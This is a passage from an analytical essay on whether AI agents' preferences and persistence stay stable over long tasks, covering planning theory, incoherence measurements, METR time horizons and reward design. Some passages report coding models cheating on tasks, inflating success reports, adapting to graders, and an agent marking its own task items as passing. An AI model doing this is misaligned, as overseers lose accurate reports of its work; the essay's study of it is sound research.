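An agent can also stay on course when its preferences change. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. People don't have time to reweigh everything constantly, so they decide some matters in advance and treat them as settled. Once they have formed an intention, they tend not to reconsider it, and they consider fewer options afterward. Someone who intends to drive to the airport on Tuesday looks for a place to park there and ignores plans that would need the car elsewhere.

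Bratman judged habits of reconsidering plans by how well they serve a person over time. It can therefore be reasonable to carry out a plan even when rethinking it would have favored a different one. Sticking with the plan saves the time that rethinking would take and lets people build further plans on it.

Suppose the coding agent chooses library B at step 20 and doesn't reconsider unless B fails to work. At step 100 it would choose A if it were made to compare the two again, but it isn't, so it finishes the export feature with B. The agent's preference has reversed without any new information, but its trajectory looks just like that of an agent that preferred B throughout, so an outcome reward would score the two the same.

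In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this account into a design for computer agents. A filter discards new options that conflict with the agent's current plans, and an override lets through those important enough to justify reconsidering those plans. They call an agent cautious if its override is sensitive and bold if it seldom reopens a decision.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared bold and cautious agents in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. The world kept changing while an agent planned. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a cautious one planned again after every step. Kinny and Georgeff measured each agent's score as a share of the points it could have earned.

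The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. But when the world changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they gave up on holes that had disappeared and went after new ones, while the bold agents kept walking toward the old ones. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to a plan unless their target disappeared, and then made a new one. These did better than agents that committed blindly.

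The agents in these experiments wanted points throughout, and only their plans changed. Still, the results suggest that a reward can favor a particular degree of persistence, depending on how fast the world changes. A code repository usually changes little except through the agent's own edits. If the comparison carries over, training on long coding tasks would favor fairly bold agents, which rarely reconsider a decision, even if they would now decide differently, and are slow to abandon a bad one.

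### Aims kept in a file

A file can hold an agent's aim, as can an instruction repeated at every step. In the Anthropic harness that divides work between two agents, the task list starts with every feature marked as failing, and the coding agent is instructed to change only that mark. An agent working through the list might rank the features differently each time it was asked and still build the same thing.

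If a developer trains a model inside such a harness, the reward favors reading the list and following it. A lasting preference among the features would add little, because the list already determines which one to work on. The same model could then lose track of what it was doing in a harness without a list, even after a lot of training on long tasks.

A list fixes only the decisions written in it. An entry for an export feature doesn't specify a library, so the agent could still switch to library B and back while working on it. The agent can fill this gap by recording which library it chose and why. But an agent that can edit the list can also delete a difficult item or mark it as passing. The list therefore keeps the agent on its task only if the agent remains disposed to respect it for the whole run.

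### Habits that paid in training

Training could also prevent wasted steps by giving an agent habits that don't express any general goal. A coding agent might learn to finish one file before opening another, to run the tests after every edit, and never to rewrite a module that passes its tests. The last habit would have kept the program on library A. An agent with enough such habits would look single-minded on any task that resembled its training, even though no ranking of outcomes guided its behavior.

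A habit differs from a goal in how it responds to evidence. Suppose a user explains that the tests are worthless and asks the agent to restructure the module anyway. An agent that wants a good program, or just a satisfied user, has a reason to restructure it. An agent with only the habit might agree with the explanation and still leave the module alone.

People who work with current coding models disagree about how much of the models' behavior is of this kind. Some point to verbal tics and inflated reports of success that persist after a user objects and the model agrees. They argue that a model trying to please the user would stop, so these behaviors are left over from training. On their account, a model can pursue a high score flexibly when a task looks like a graded test, yet show mostly fixed habits in everyday work.

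Critics reply that models also cheat fairly regularly on everyday coding tasks, and that experiments show models adapting to what they believe a grader wants. Both sides accept that models adapt in this way, and they disagree mainly about how much this explains their behavior in ordinary use. Some also suspect that cheating depends more on how long the model works without anyone checking in than on whether the task looks like a test.

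The line between habits and goals may not be sharp either. A habit can depend on what the model has worked out about its situation, and more varied training could increase that dependence. Eventually the habit might be hard to tell apart from the pursuit of a goal. Fixed habits seem the least likely of all the arrangements to survive training on long and varied tasks because, as Soares argues, the agent keeps meeting obstacles that none of its habits cover.

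### What an agent gains by filling the gaps

The sceptical view also has to answer the argument of Wentworth and Lorell, who hold that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, by its own standards, if it completes them. They compare such an agent to a committee whose members can each veto a change. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Their utilities are as follows:

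| Topping | John | David |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. In a hypothetical run of 200 evenings, they have mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy on 100, and have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni on the other 100. With the vetoes, they eat mushroom 100 times and anchovy 100 times. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy 100 times and pepperoni 100 times. Pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so each gains 100 units of utility.

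The numbers won't always balance. If there were 200 evenings of the second kind, David would give up too much anchovy by dropping the veto every time. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the agreement. David would drop the veto with probability one half, which again keeps the total amount of anchovy the same. They argue that a similar gain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third, as with Thornley's A, A-minus and B. Once no such trio is left, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences.

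The argument suits reinforcement learning well. John and David compare only the two toppings in front of them, so it is odd that they would sign a contract for the sake of future evenings. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution, or the gradient descent that trains a neural network could instead make the change for them in advance. The gain appears only on average over many evenings, and training likewise compares many attempts.

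Thornley first answers that the loss comes from shortsightedness. Under what he calls the Caprice Rule, an agent never makes a series of trades if another available series would end in something at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David know that they can swap anchovy for pepperoni afterward, they won't end up with mushroom, even without a contract.

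Wentworth replied that agents often don't know which trades will come up, and that small decision trees hide this. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain trade as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that pepperoni will be available after anchovy and, if it is, the agent will take it with probability $p$. Accepting anchovy now then gives pepperoni with probability $0.5p$ and anchovy otherwise. Whether or not the agent ranks this lottery against mushroom, it doesn't have to choose something it ranks below an available alternative.

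He conceded that an optimizer with foresight might complete the preferences of a shortsighted agent, and that gradient descent might make this hard to avoid. But he argued that completing them helps only if some situations are more likely than others. Suppose that half the time, an agent that chooses B over A later gets a chance at A-plus, which is better than A, so choosing A was a mistake. The other half of the time, choosing A leads to a chance at B-plus, so choosing B was the mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, its chance of a mistake is

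$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5,$$

whatever $p$ is, so a fixed preference for A or B doesn't help. If the proportions are 60% and 40%, always choosing B lowers the chance of a mistake to 40%, but no fixed preference can lower it further. Foresight can. Real tasks are rarely so balanced, however, and an optimizer could make use of any regularity in them. Thornley's example shows that completing preferences doesn't always pay, which is weaker than showing that training won't do it.

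A commenter objected that the Caprice Rule itself completes an agent's preferences, because each arbitrary choice restricts the later ones. Petersen examines this worry with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers hay. Some restriction does occur when options the agent hadn't known about turn up later, but Petersen proves that it is limited. If the options fall into groups and the agent can compare options only within a group, it can still choose freely among the best options of the different groups.

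Wentworth answered Petersen that what matters is how the agent behaves after its first choice, and that from then on it acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that the same agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, whereas one with a strict preference would not. Both points favor the sceptical view of what training selects. An agent that picks a library arbitrarily and stays with it behaves like one that prefers that library, so within an episode both earn the same reward for the finished program.

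An agent with a complete ranking may still be simpler to build, since it doesn't need a record of what it has turned down. But some of the comparisons needed to complete a ranking take a lot of thought, and an agent that settles them hastily could create the cycles that send it back to where it started. Neither Wentworth and Lorell nor Petersen measures which arrangement is easier for a neural network to learn.

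## The view that agents become less coherent as tasks grow longer

The first two views are based on what a reward ought to favor. A third is based on how agents behave, and its strongest form is that more intelligent agents are less coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher now at Anthropic, called this the hot mess theory of intelligence and tested it in 2023 with a small survey. Volunteers listed 60 entries in all, covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The raters were researchers in machine learning or neuroscience, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them the hypothesis. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this was true among living creatures, organizations and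 machine-learning models.

The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas. They had to judge how well an entity's behavior fits a single fixed utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first two because it has one simple aim. Google does badly on them because it does many unrelated things, and it would still do badly if its departments never undid one another's work. Only the third concerns the waste that comes from changing one's mind. Sohl-Dickstein also accepted that clever entities might look incoherent only because people can't follow their reasons.

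### Errors that differ from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, with Sohl-Dickstein among the authors. They ran one fixed model on the same task, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the individual results scatter around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

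$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i},$$

where $i$ runs over the tasks. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0. A model scores 1 if its average result is right and all its errors are scatter around it.

On coding tasks, a result is 1 if the agent's program passes a given test and 0 if it fails. Suppose one agent passes the test for the export feature in 8 runs out of 10. Its error is 0.2, which consists of 0.04 of squared bias and 0.16 of variance, so its error-incoherence is 80%. A second agent passes in 2 runs out of 10. Its error is 0.8, which consists of 0.64 of squared bias and the same 0.16 of variance, so its error-incoherence is 20%. The better agent is the more "incoherent" one. In general, if an agent passes a test with probability $p$, then

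$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}},$$

and variance makes up exactly $p$ of the error. Over many tests, error-incoherence is high if most of an agent's failures are on tests that it often passes in other runs.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as its attitude to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split based on the probabilities a model assigns to each answer.

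On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting each model's runs at their median length. The longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were less consistent. On the coding tasks, this means the longer runs spread their failures over more of the tests instead of failing the same few each time.

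Asking a model to reason for longer did not have this effect. Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So length itself may not make errors inconsistent. When nobody asked for a long run, it may be long because the model got into difficulty.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

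### A model trained to go downhill

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models on a task with a single known objective. They took a function of four variables,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b),$$

which is shaped like a long, narrow valley with its lowest point at $b$. A conventional optimizer produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 small downhill steps each, and the researchers trained models of different sizes to predict the next step from the current position. They then let each model follow its own predictions from new starting points. If its paths missed $b$ in the same direction on average, that counted as bias, and if they scattered, that counted as variance.

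As models grew larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error. This share, called error-incoherence, also rose as the models took more steps. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence of steps.

This case is useful because the training data contained no second objective for a model to switch to. A small error in one step took the model to a slightly wrong position, and further errors built up from there. Behavior can therefore become less consistent over a long run without any change in the agent's goal. The models had also trained only on the optimizer's own paths, so they had no practice in recovering from their mistakes, which an agent does get when it learns from its own complete attempts.

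The paper's explanation, which it doesn't test, is that language models are dynamical systems, meaning their state changes over time according to a rule, and that only training makes them act as optimizers. Each word or action moves the model one step along a path through an enormous space of possible states. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the rules such a system could follow optimize one fixed objective. Larger models have more possible states, which makes it harder to train them to stay on course throughout. Random errors also accumulate along the path unless something corrects them.

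Critics replied that nearly every useful property is just as rare among dynamical systems, and that AI companies are working hard to build systems that pursue difficult goals over long periods. One of the paper's authors agreed that such properties are rare and said this was the point, since they all take work to achieve. The author added that companies try to reduce a model's total error without specifically targeting how it divides into bias and variance.

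Reinforcement learning may apply such pressure anyway. If a model fails in only some of its runs, the algorithm can reinforce the successful ones, but it can't select against a failure that occurs in every run. Inconsistent failures are therefore the easiest for an outcome reward to correct, at least on the training tasks.

### What the measure leaves out

One published criticism is that error-incoherence has little to do with ordinary incoherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, and a model that is almost always right counts as very incoherent if its few mistakes are random. One critic imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why anyone should find its "incoherence" reassuring.

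The paper's authors accepted part of this criticism. One wrote that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that a more precise name would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency." They revised the paper and their blog summary to refer to incoherence in errors. But an author argued that the measure is still relevant to safety because if a model's departures from its training goal vary from one run to the next, its copies are less likely to work together toward the same wrong goal.

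Another critic questioned whether long reasoning causes the inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. Comparing long and short runs of the same question doesn't rule this out. It also can't show whether the length or the inconsistency came first, since an agent that makes an unusual mistake early may need many more actions to deal with it.

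The measure has a more serious limitation for studying stable preferences, because it compares the results of separate runs and can miss changes of aim within a run. In their blog summary, Hägele and colleagues illustrate the failures they expect with an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. That AI has abandoned its aim mid-run. But if it did the same in every run, the meltdown would count as bias, and its error-incoherence would be 0.

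The coding agent from the earlier example shows that the measure can mislead in both directions. Suppose that in all 30 runs it moves to library B, moves back to A, and runs out of steps before it finishes the export feature. Its errors are perfectly consistent because it fails the same tests each time, even though it undoes its own work in every run. Now suppose that it picks a library at random at the start of each run and never reconsiders, and that programs built on B fail one test. Half of its runs fail that test, although it never reverses a decision. A researcher would have to look at what the agent did within each run to find reversals.

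### The growing length of tasks that agents complete

If agents became badly incoherent on long tasks, and more capable agents were no better, one would expect progress on long tasks to stall. The nonprofit METR measures this progress with time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

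METR leaves out tasks that split easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. An agent that kept losing track of its aim would have trouble with such a task. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that newer models were much less likely than an older one to repeat failed actions.

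These figures are strong evidence against the idea that useful persistence fails to grow with capability. They don't contradict the measurements of Hägele and colleagues, since a model can make far fewer errors while a larger share of its remaining errors is random. They also don't show that an agent keeps the same preferences for 27 hours, because the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR notes that agents usually work several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions.

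METR's repeated runs do allow a rough check on how consistent failures are. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Taking those thirds at face value, let $q$ be the average success rate on the mixed tasks. The share of error that comes from variance is then at most

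$$\frac{q(1-q)}{1+(1-q)},$$

which never exceeds about 17%. By this calculation, most of GPT-5's error on these tasks was consistent. METR runs each task only about six times, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed may be ones it would occasionally complete. The calculation also uses success on whole tasks, while Hägele and colleagues scored individual tests. Even so, it is hard to square with the idea that failures on hour-long tasks are mostly random.

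The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Progress also varies by type of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Such tasks have no automatic check that an agent could use to detect that it had strayed from the task.

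### Whether agents fail faster as they go on

A time horizon gives one point on the curve of success rate against task length, and the shape of the whole curve might show whether agents deteriorate during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested the simplest shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, like the amount of a radioactive substance over each half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

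The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15. Ord's explanation was that an agent has to get every subtask in a long task right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

An agent with a fixed chance of ruinously changing its mind at every step would fit this model. If its preferences became less stable as the run went on, its failure rate would rise, and it would do worse on long tasks than a constant rate implies. A second parameter, $k$, allows for this. With a 50% horizon of $h$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ becomes

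$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

The failure rate rises during a task if $k$ is above 1, stays constant if $k$ is 1, and falls if $k$ is below 1. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the formula gives the following success rates:

| Failure rate during the task | $k$ | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rising | 1.5 | 92% | 50% | 0.4% |
| Constant | 1 | 84% | 50% | 6% |
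| Falling, as fitted to AI agents | 0.6 | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| Falling, as fitted to people | 0.37 | 66% | 50% | 31% |

Gus Hamilton fitted this kind of curve to METR's data and found that $k$ was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. Because of this result, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The value of $k$ had changed little over the years, and newer models did better mainly because their failure rate was lower throughout the task.

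This looks like the opposite of what growing drift would predict, but a falling failure rate can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in a footnote to the original proposal. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard one with probability 0.3, and half the tasks are of each kind. It completes 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and about 38% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third, though it is constant within each task, because the hard tasks tend to fail sooner and leave a larger share of easy ones.

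Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve of the kind Hamilton fitted, with $k$ below 1, could come from tasks on which the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which is the case, because each task has only one length and the data record only whether the agent completed it.

Running each task several times shows how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If they differ a lot, two runs of the same task will usually succeed or fail together. Zhao used this agreement between runs to correct METR's data for differences among tasks. In the newer of two datasets, the main analysis pointed to a rising failure rate for nine of the ten leading models. When Zhao kept only the tasks with times measured from human attempts, the analysis pointed to a rising rate for none of them. Interpreting either result as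 a change during a run also requires assuming that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task of the same length as that opening.

Zhao tested that assumption on an arithmetic exercise. The model Qwen3-8B received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to compute

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

for 24 steps or for 48. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions. In the first experiment, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer versions. Further tests traced most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b, to the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, with the correct value to start from, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task.

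So a model can do worse at the same work because the work is part of a longer task. But each step in this exercise has one right answer, and the model has no competing options to rank. The exercise also involves no tools or files, so the effect may differ for agents. Still, the result means that a rising failure rate, even if researchers established one, would not be enough to show that preferences were drifting.

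Long tasks may also be harder for reasons that have little to do with how far into the task an agent is. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post based on its author's experience at METR, suggests that long tasks require more judgment, more specialized knowledge and better time management. The author observes that models often persist with a failing approach when they should switch. Such an agent wastes steps because it changes its plans too rarely.

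## When a reversal lowers the reward, and by how much

An agent that undoes its own work loses steps, but this lowers an outcome reward only if the agent needed those steps to finish. A small invented task illustrates how much this condition matters. Its numbers don't come from any real agent.

### A task of 100 pieces

Suppose a job has 100 pieces that an agent must put in place one after another. At each step, the agent adds the next piece with probability $1-p$ and removes the most recent one with probability $p$. If no pieces are in place, a removal does nothing. A removal stands for any change of mind that undoes finished work.

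Let $h_n$ be the expected number of steps to get from $n$ pieces to $n+1$. With no pieces in place, the agent only has to wait for a step that adds one, so $h_0 = 1/(1-p)$. With $n$ pieces in place, it takes one step, and if that step removes a piece, it has to replace the piece and then try again:

$$h_n = 1 + p\,(h_{n-1} + h_n), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_n = \frac{1 + p\,h_{n-1}}{1-p}.$$

Adding up $h_0$ to $h_{99}$ gives the expected number of steps $T$ for the whole job when $p$ is below one half:

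$$E[T] = \frac{100}{1-2p} - \frac{p}{(1-2p)^2}\left[1-\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{100}\right].$$

The first term reflects an average gain of $1-2p$ pieces per step. The rest is a small correction for removals attempted when there are no pieces to remove. An agent with $p=0$ needs 100 steps, one with $p=0.1$ about 125, and one with $p=0.4$ about 490. At $p=0.5$, $h_n = 2(n+1)$, so the total is 10,100 steps.

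If the agent has a limit of 200 steps and earns a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, it always finishes with $p=0$. With $p=0.1$ it removes about a dozen pieces in a typical run but fails less than once in ten million runs, so it earns practically the same reward. Small changes matter much more near $p=0.25$, where raising $p$ from 0.25 to 0.26 lowers the chance of finishing from about 56% to 43%. At $p=0.4$ the agent almost never finishes, and lowering $p$ slightly wouldn't change that.

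Selection therefore acts mainly near $p=0.25$, where the expected number of steps is about equal to the limit. For a job of $N$ pieces with a limit of $L$ steps, the corresponding value is roughly

$$p^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{N}{L}\right).$$

If the step limit grows in proportion to the task, a longer task leaves $p^*$ unchanged but makes the completion rate drop more steeply around it. With 100 pieces and 200 steps, an agent with $p=0.24$ finishes about 68% of the time and one with $p=0.26$ about 43%. With 1,000 pieces and 2,000 steps, they finish about 86% and 16% of the time. An agent with $p=0.1$ almost always finishes both tasks. In this model, longer tasks select more strongly against reversals only in agents that are already close to running out of steps. Selecting against rare reversals requires a tight limit. A limit of 110 steps for 100 pieces would lower $p^*$ to about 0.05.

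Common training methods add to this effect because they compare a group of attempts at the same task and learn nothing when every attempt in the group earns the same reward. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate that if a model solves a task 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. In the 100-piece task, about half the groups would be wasted this way at $p=0.3$. At $p=0.1$ almost every group consists entirely of successes, and the algorithm learns nothing from those groups either.

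The model spreads reversals evenly over the run, but a real agent may throw away a lot of work at once. Suppose an agent that otherwise only adds pieces discards its first 90 in one step and starts again. It finishes after 191 steps and loses no reward. If it does this twice, it needs 282 steps and fails.

### Charging for steps

A developer can make every lost step lower the reward by subtracting a small amount for each step taken, or by using a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies the final reward by $\gamma^T$ if the agent finishes at step $T$. The table applies each method to the 100-piece task with a limit of 200 steps, using a penalty of 0.001 per step and a discount factor of 0.99.

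| $p$ | Expected steps without a limit | Finishes within 200 steps | Average reward with step cost | Average reward with discount |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 125 | 100% | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 166 | 97% | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 199 | 56% | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 248 | 8% | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 490 | 0% | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 10,100 | 0% | −0.20 | 0.00 |

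Each removal now adds two steps, one to take the piece away and one to put it back. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the reward by about 0.025 with the step cost, and by more than a fifth of the reward with the discount. Training can therefore select against reversals even in an agent that always finishes.

The step cost can also make quitting more rewarding than continuing. An agent with $p=0.3$ earns −0.12 on average, but it would earn about 0 if it quit at the first step. Training with this reward would therefore teach the agent to abandon the job, though the reward was meant to stop it from undoing its work.

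Discounting never makes the reward negative here, but it can have a similar effect in practice. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained language-model agents to complete everyday tasks across several apps. They found that discounting made runs shorter but also made the agents fail the hard tasks. On one test set, their largest model completed 75% of tasks after training on the outcome alone, but only 57% after training with a method that used progress rewards and a discount factor of 0.95 per turn. They attribute the lower score to the discount. At that rate, a reward 50 turns away counts for less than 8% of its value.

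Developers can avoid rewarding early surrender by charging only successful runs for their length. In *FrogNano* (2026), a method for training a small coding agent, a success that uses $n$ tokens earns

$$R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n \le N\\ 1-\alpha\ln(n/N) & \text{if } n>N,\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is a free allowance and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. A run that solves the task but hits a limit earns 0.5, and a failure earns 0 however long it took. However, the method discards groups of attempts that all have the same result before applying the penalty. It would discard nearly every group from an agent with $p=0.1$ in the 100-piece task, and so never teach it to stop removing pieces. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a bonus that compares successful runs of the same task and favors the shorter ones. That can distinguish between two successes, though not if both contain the same detour.

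Some rewards deliberately tolerate some extra work. *SearchArt* (2026) uses a reward for search agents that stays level across a range of run lengths and falls quadratically beyond it, to discourage loops and redundant searches. *GeoDisaster* (2026) penalizes the behavior more directly, subtracting for repeated actions, unnecessary replanning and recovery loops as well as for length. But to count unnecessary replanning, someone has to decide which changes of plan were unnecessary, which is the same problem as telling a reversal from a revision.

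### Estimates that agree from one step to the next

Dynamic programming, a standard method for planning a sequence of decisions, gives a more general account of when an agent's choices are consistent over time. John Wentworth explains it by comparing an agent with a cache, a table in which a program stores results it has already computed. In a table of Fibonacci numbers, each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If the table contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the rest of the table contains. If every entry passes this test and the first two are correct, the whole table is correct.

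An agent could keep a similar table of values. For each situation $s$ and time $t$, the entry $V_t(s)$ is the value of the best final result it can still reach. At the last step $T$, the entries are just the agent's utilities $u$ for the possible results. Every earlier entry must equal the best entry the agent can reach in one step:

$$V_T(s)=u(s), \qquad V_t(s)=\max_a V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to. This is a simple form of the Bellman equation. If it holds throughout the table, an agent that always moves to the best next entry will get the best final result available.

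The equation is the same for any utilities, because they appear only in the last row, so an agent can want any result and still pass the test. It fails if it calculates its early entries from one ranking of results and its late entries from another. For example, if the agent values a finished program on library B at 1 until step 50 and at 0 from step 51, its estimates from before and after the change don't together satisfy the equation, and its work toward B may be wasted.

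Wentworth also considers an agent with no table of values, whose choices are all an observer knows about it. If the choices form a cycle, as the traveler's do, a table can fit them only when all the options in the cycle have equal value and the agent broke the ties in a circle. With enough such cycles, every result has the same value, and the agent isn't pursuing any of them.

Such ties are common under an outcome reward. In the 100-piece task, the value is 1 as long as the number of steps left is at least the number of missing pieces. With 50 pieces missing and 120 steps left, the agent can still finish whether it adds a piece or removes one, so both choices have value 1. A perfect planner could remove pieces for a while, and a removal would be a mistake only if the planner had fewer than two steps to spare. A step cost of $c$ breaks the tie, because each removal then lowers the best achievable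 reward by $2c$.

This kind of consistency restricts an agent only if it cares about distant results. If the agent can also receive a reward at every step, one can make any table of values correct by solving the equation for the step rewards. Going in circles may then be the best policy, as with Shah's utility functions.

### Rewards that pay for circling

Developers often add rewards for partial progress, since an agent that gets no reward until the end of a long task may never learn how to do it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting the reward each time it headed toward the goal. This behavior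 doesn't require unstable preferences, because an agent that always wanted as much reward as possible would do the same.

Toryn Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of an agent moving along a row of positions. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the developer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. An agent with no time limit can therefore earn more by repeating the trip than by reaching the goal. The solution is to also subtract 3 for each move back. A trip forward and back then loses 2, as it did before the developer changed the rewards.

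Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. Give each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can stand for how close the agent is to finishing. For each move from $s$ to $s'$, add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. This addition, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged. The proof starts from the Bellman equation for $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterward:

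$$Q(s,a) = E\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Now define $\hat Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\hat Q(s,a) = E\left[R + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\right],$$

which is the Bellman equation for the task with the added reward. In any one situation, $\hat Q$ is lower than $Q$ by the same amount for every action, so the best action is still the best. Without discounting, the potential also has to be zero at the end of the task. Ng and colleagues showed that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

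Eric Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that for several learning algorithms these added rewards have the same effect as using the potentials as initial value estimates. They give the agent advance information about which situations are promising, without giving it a new goal.

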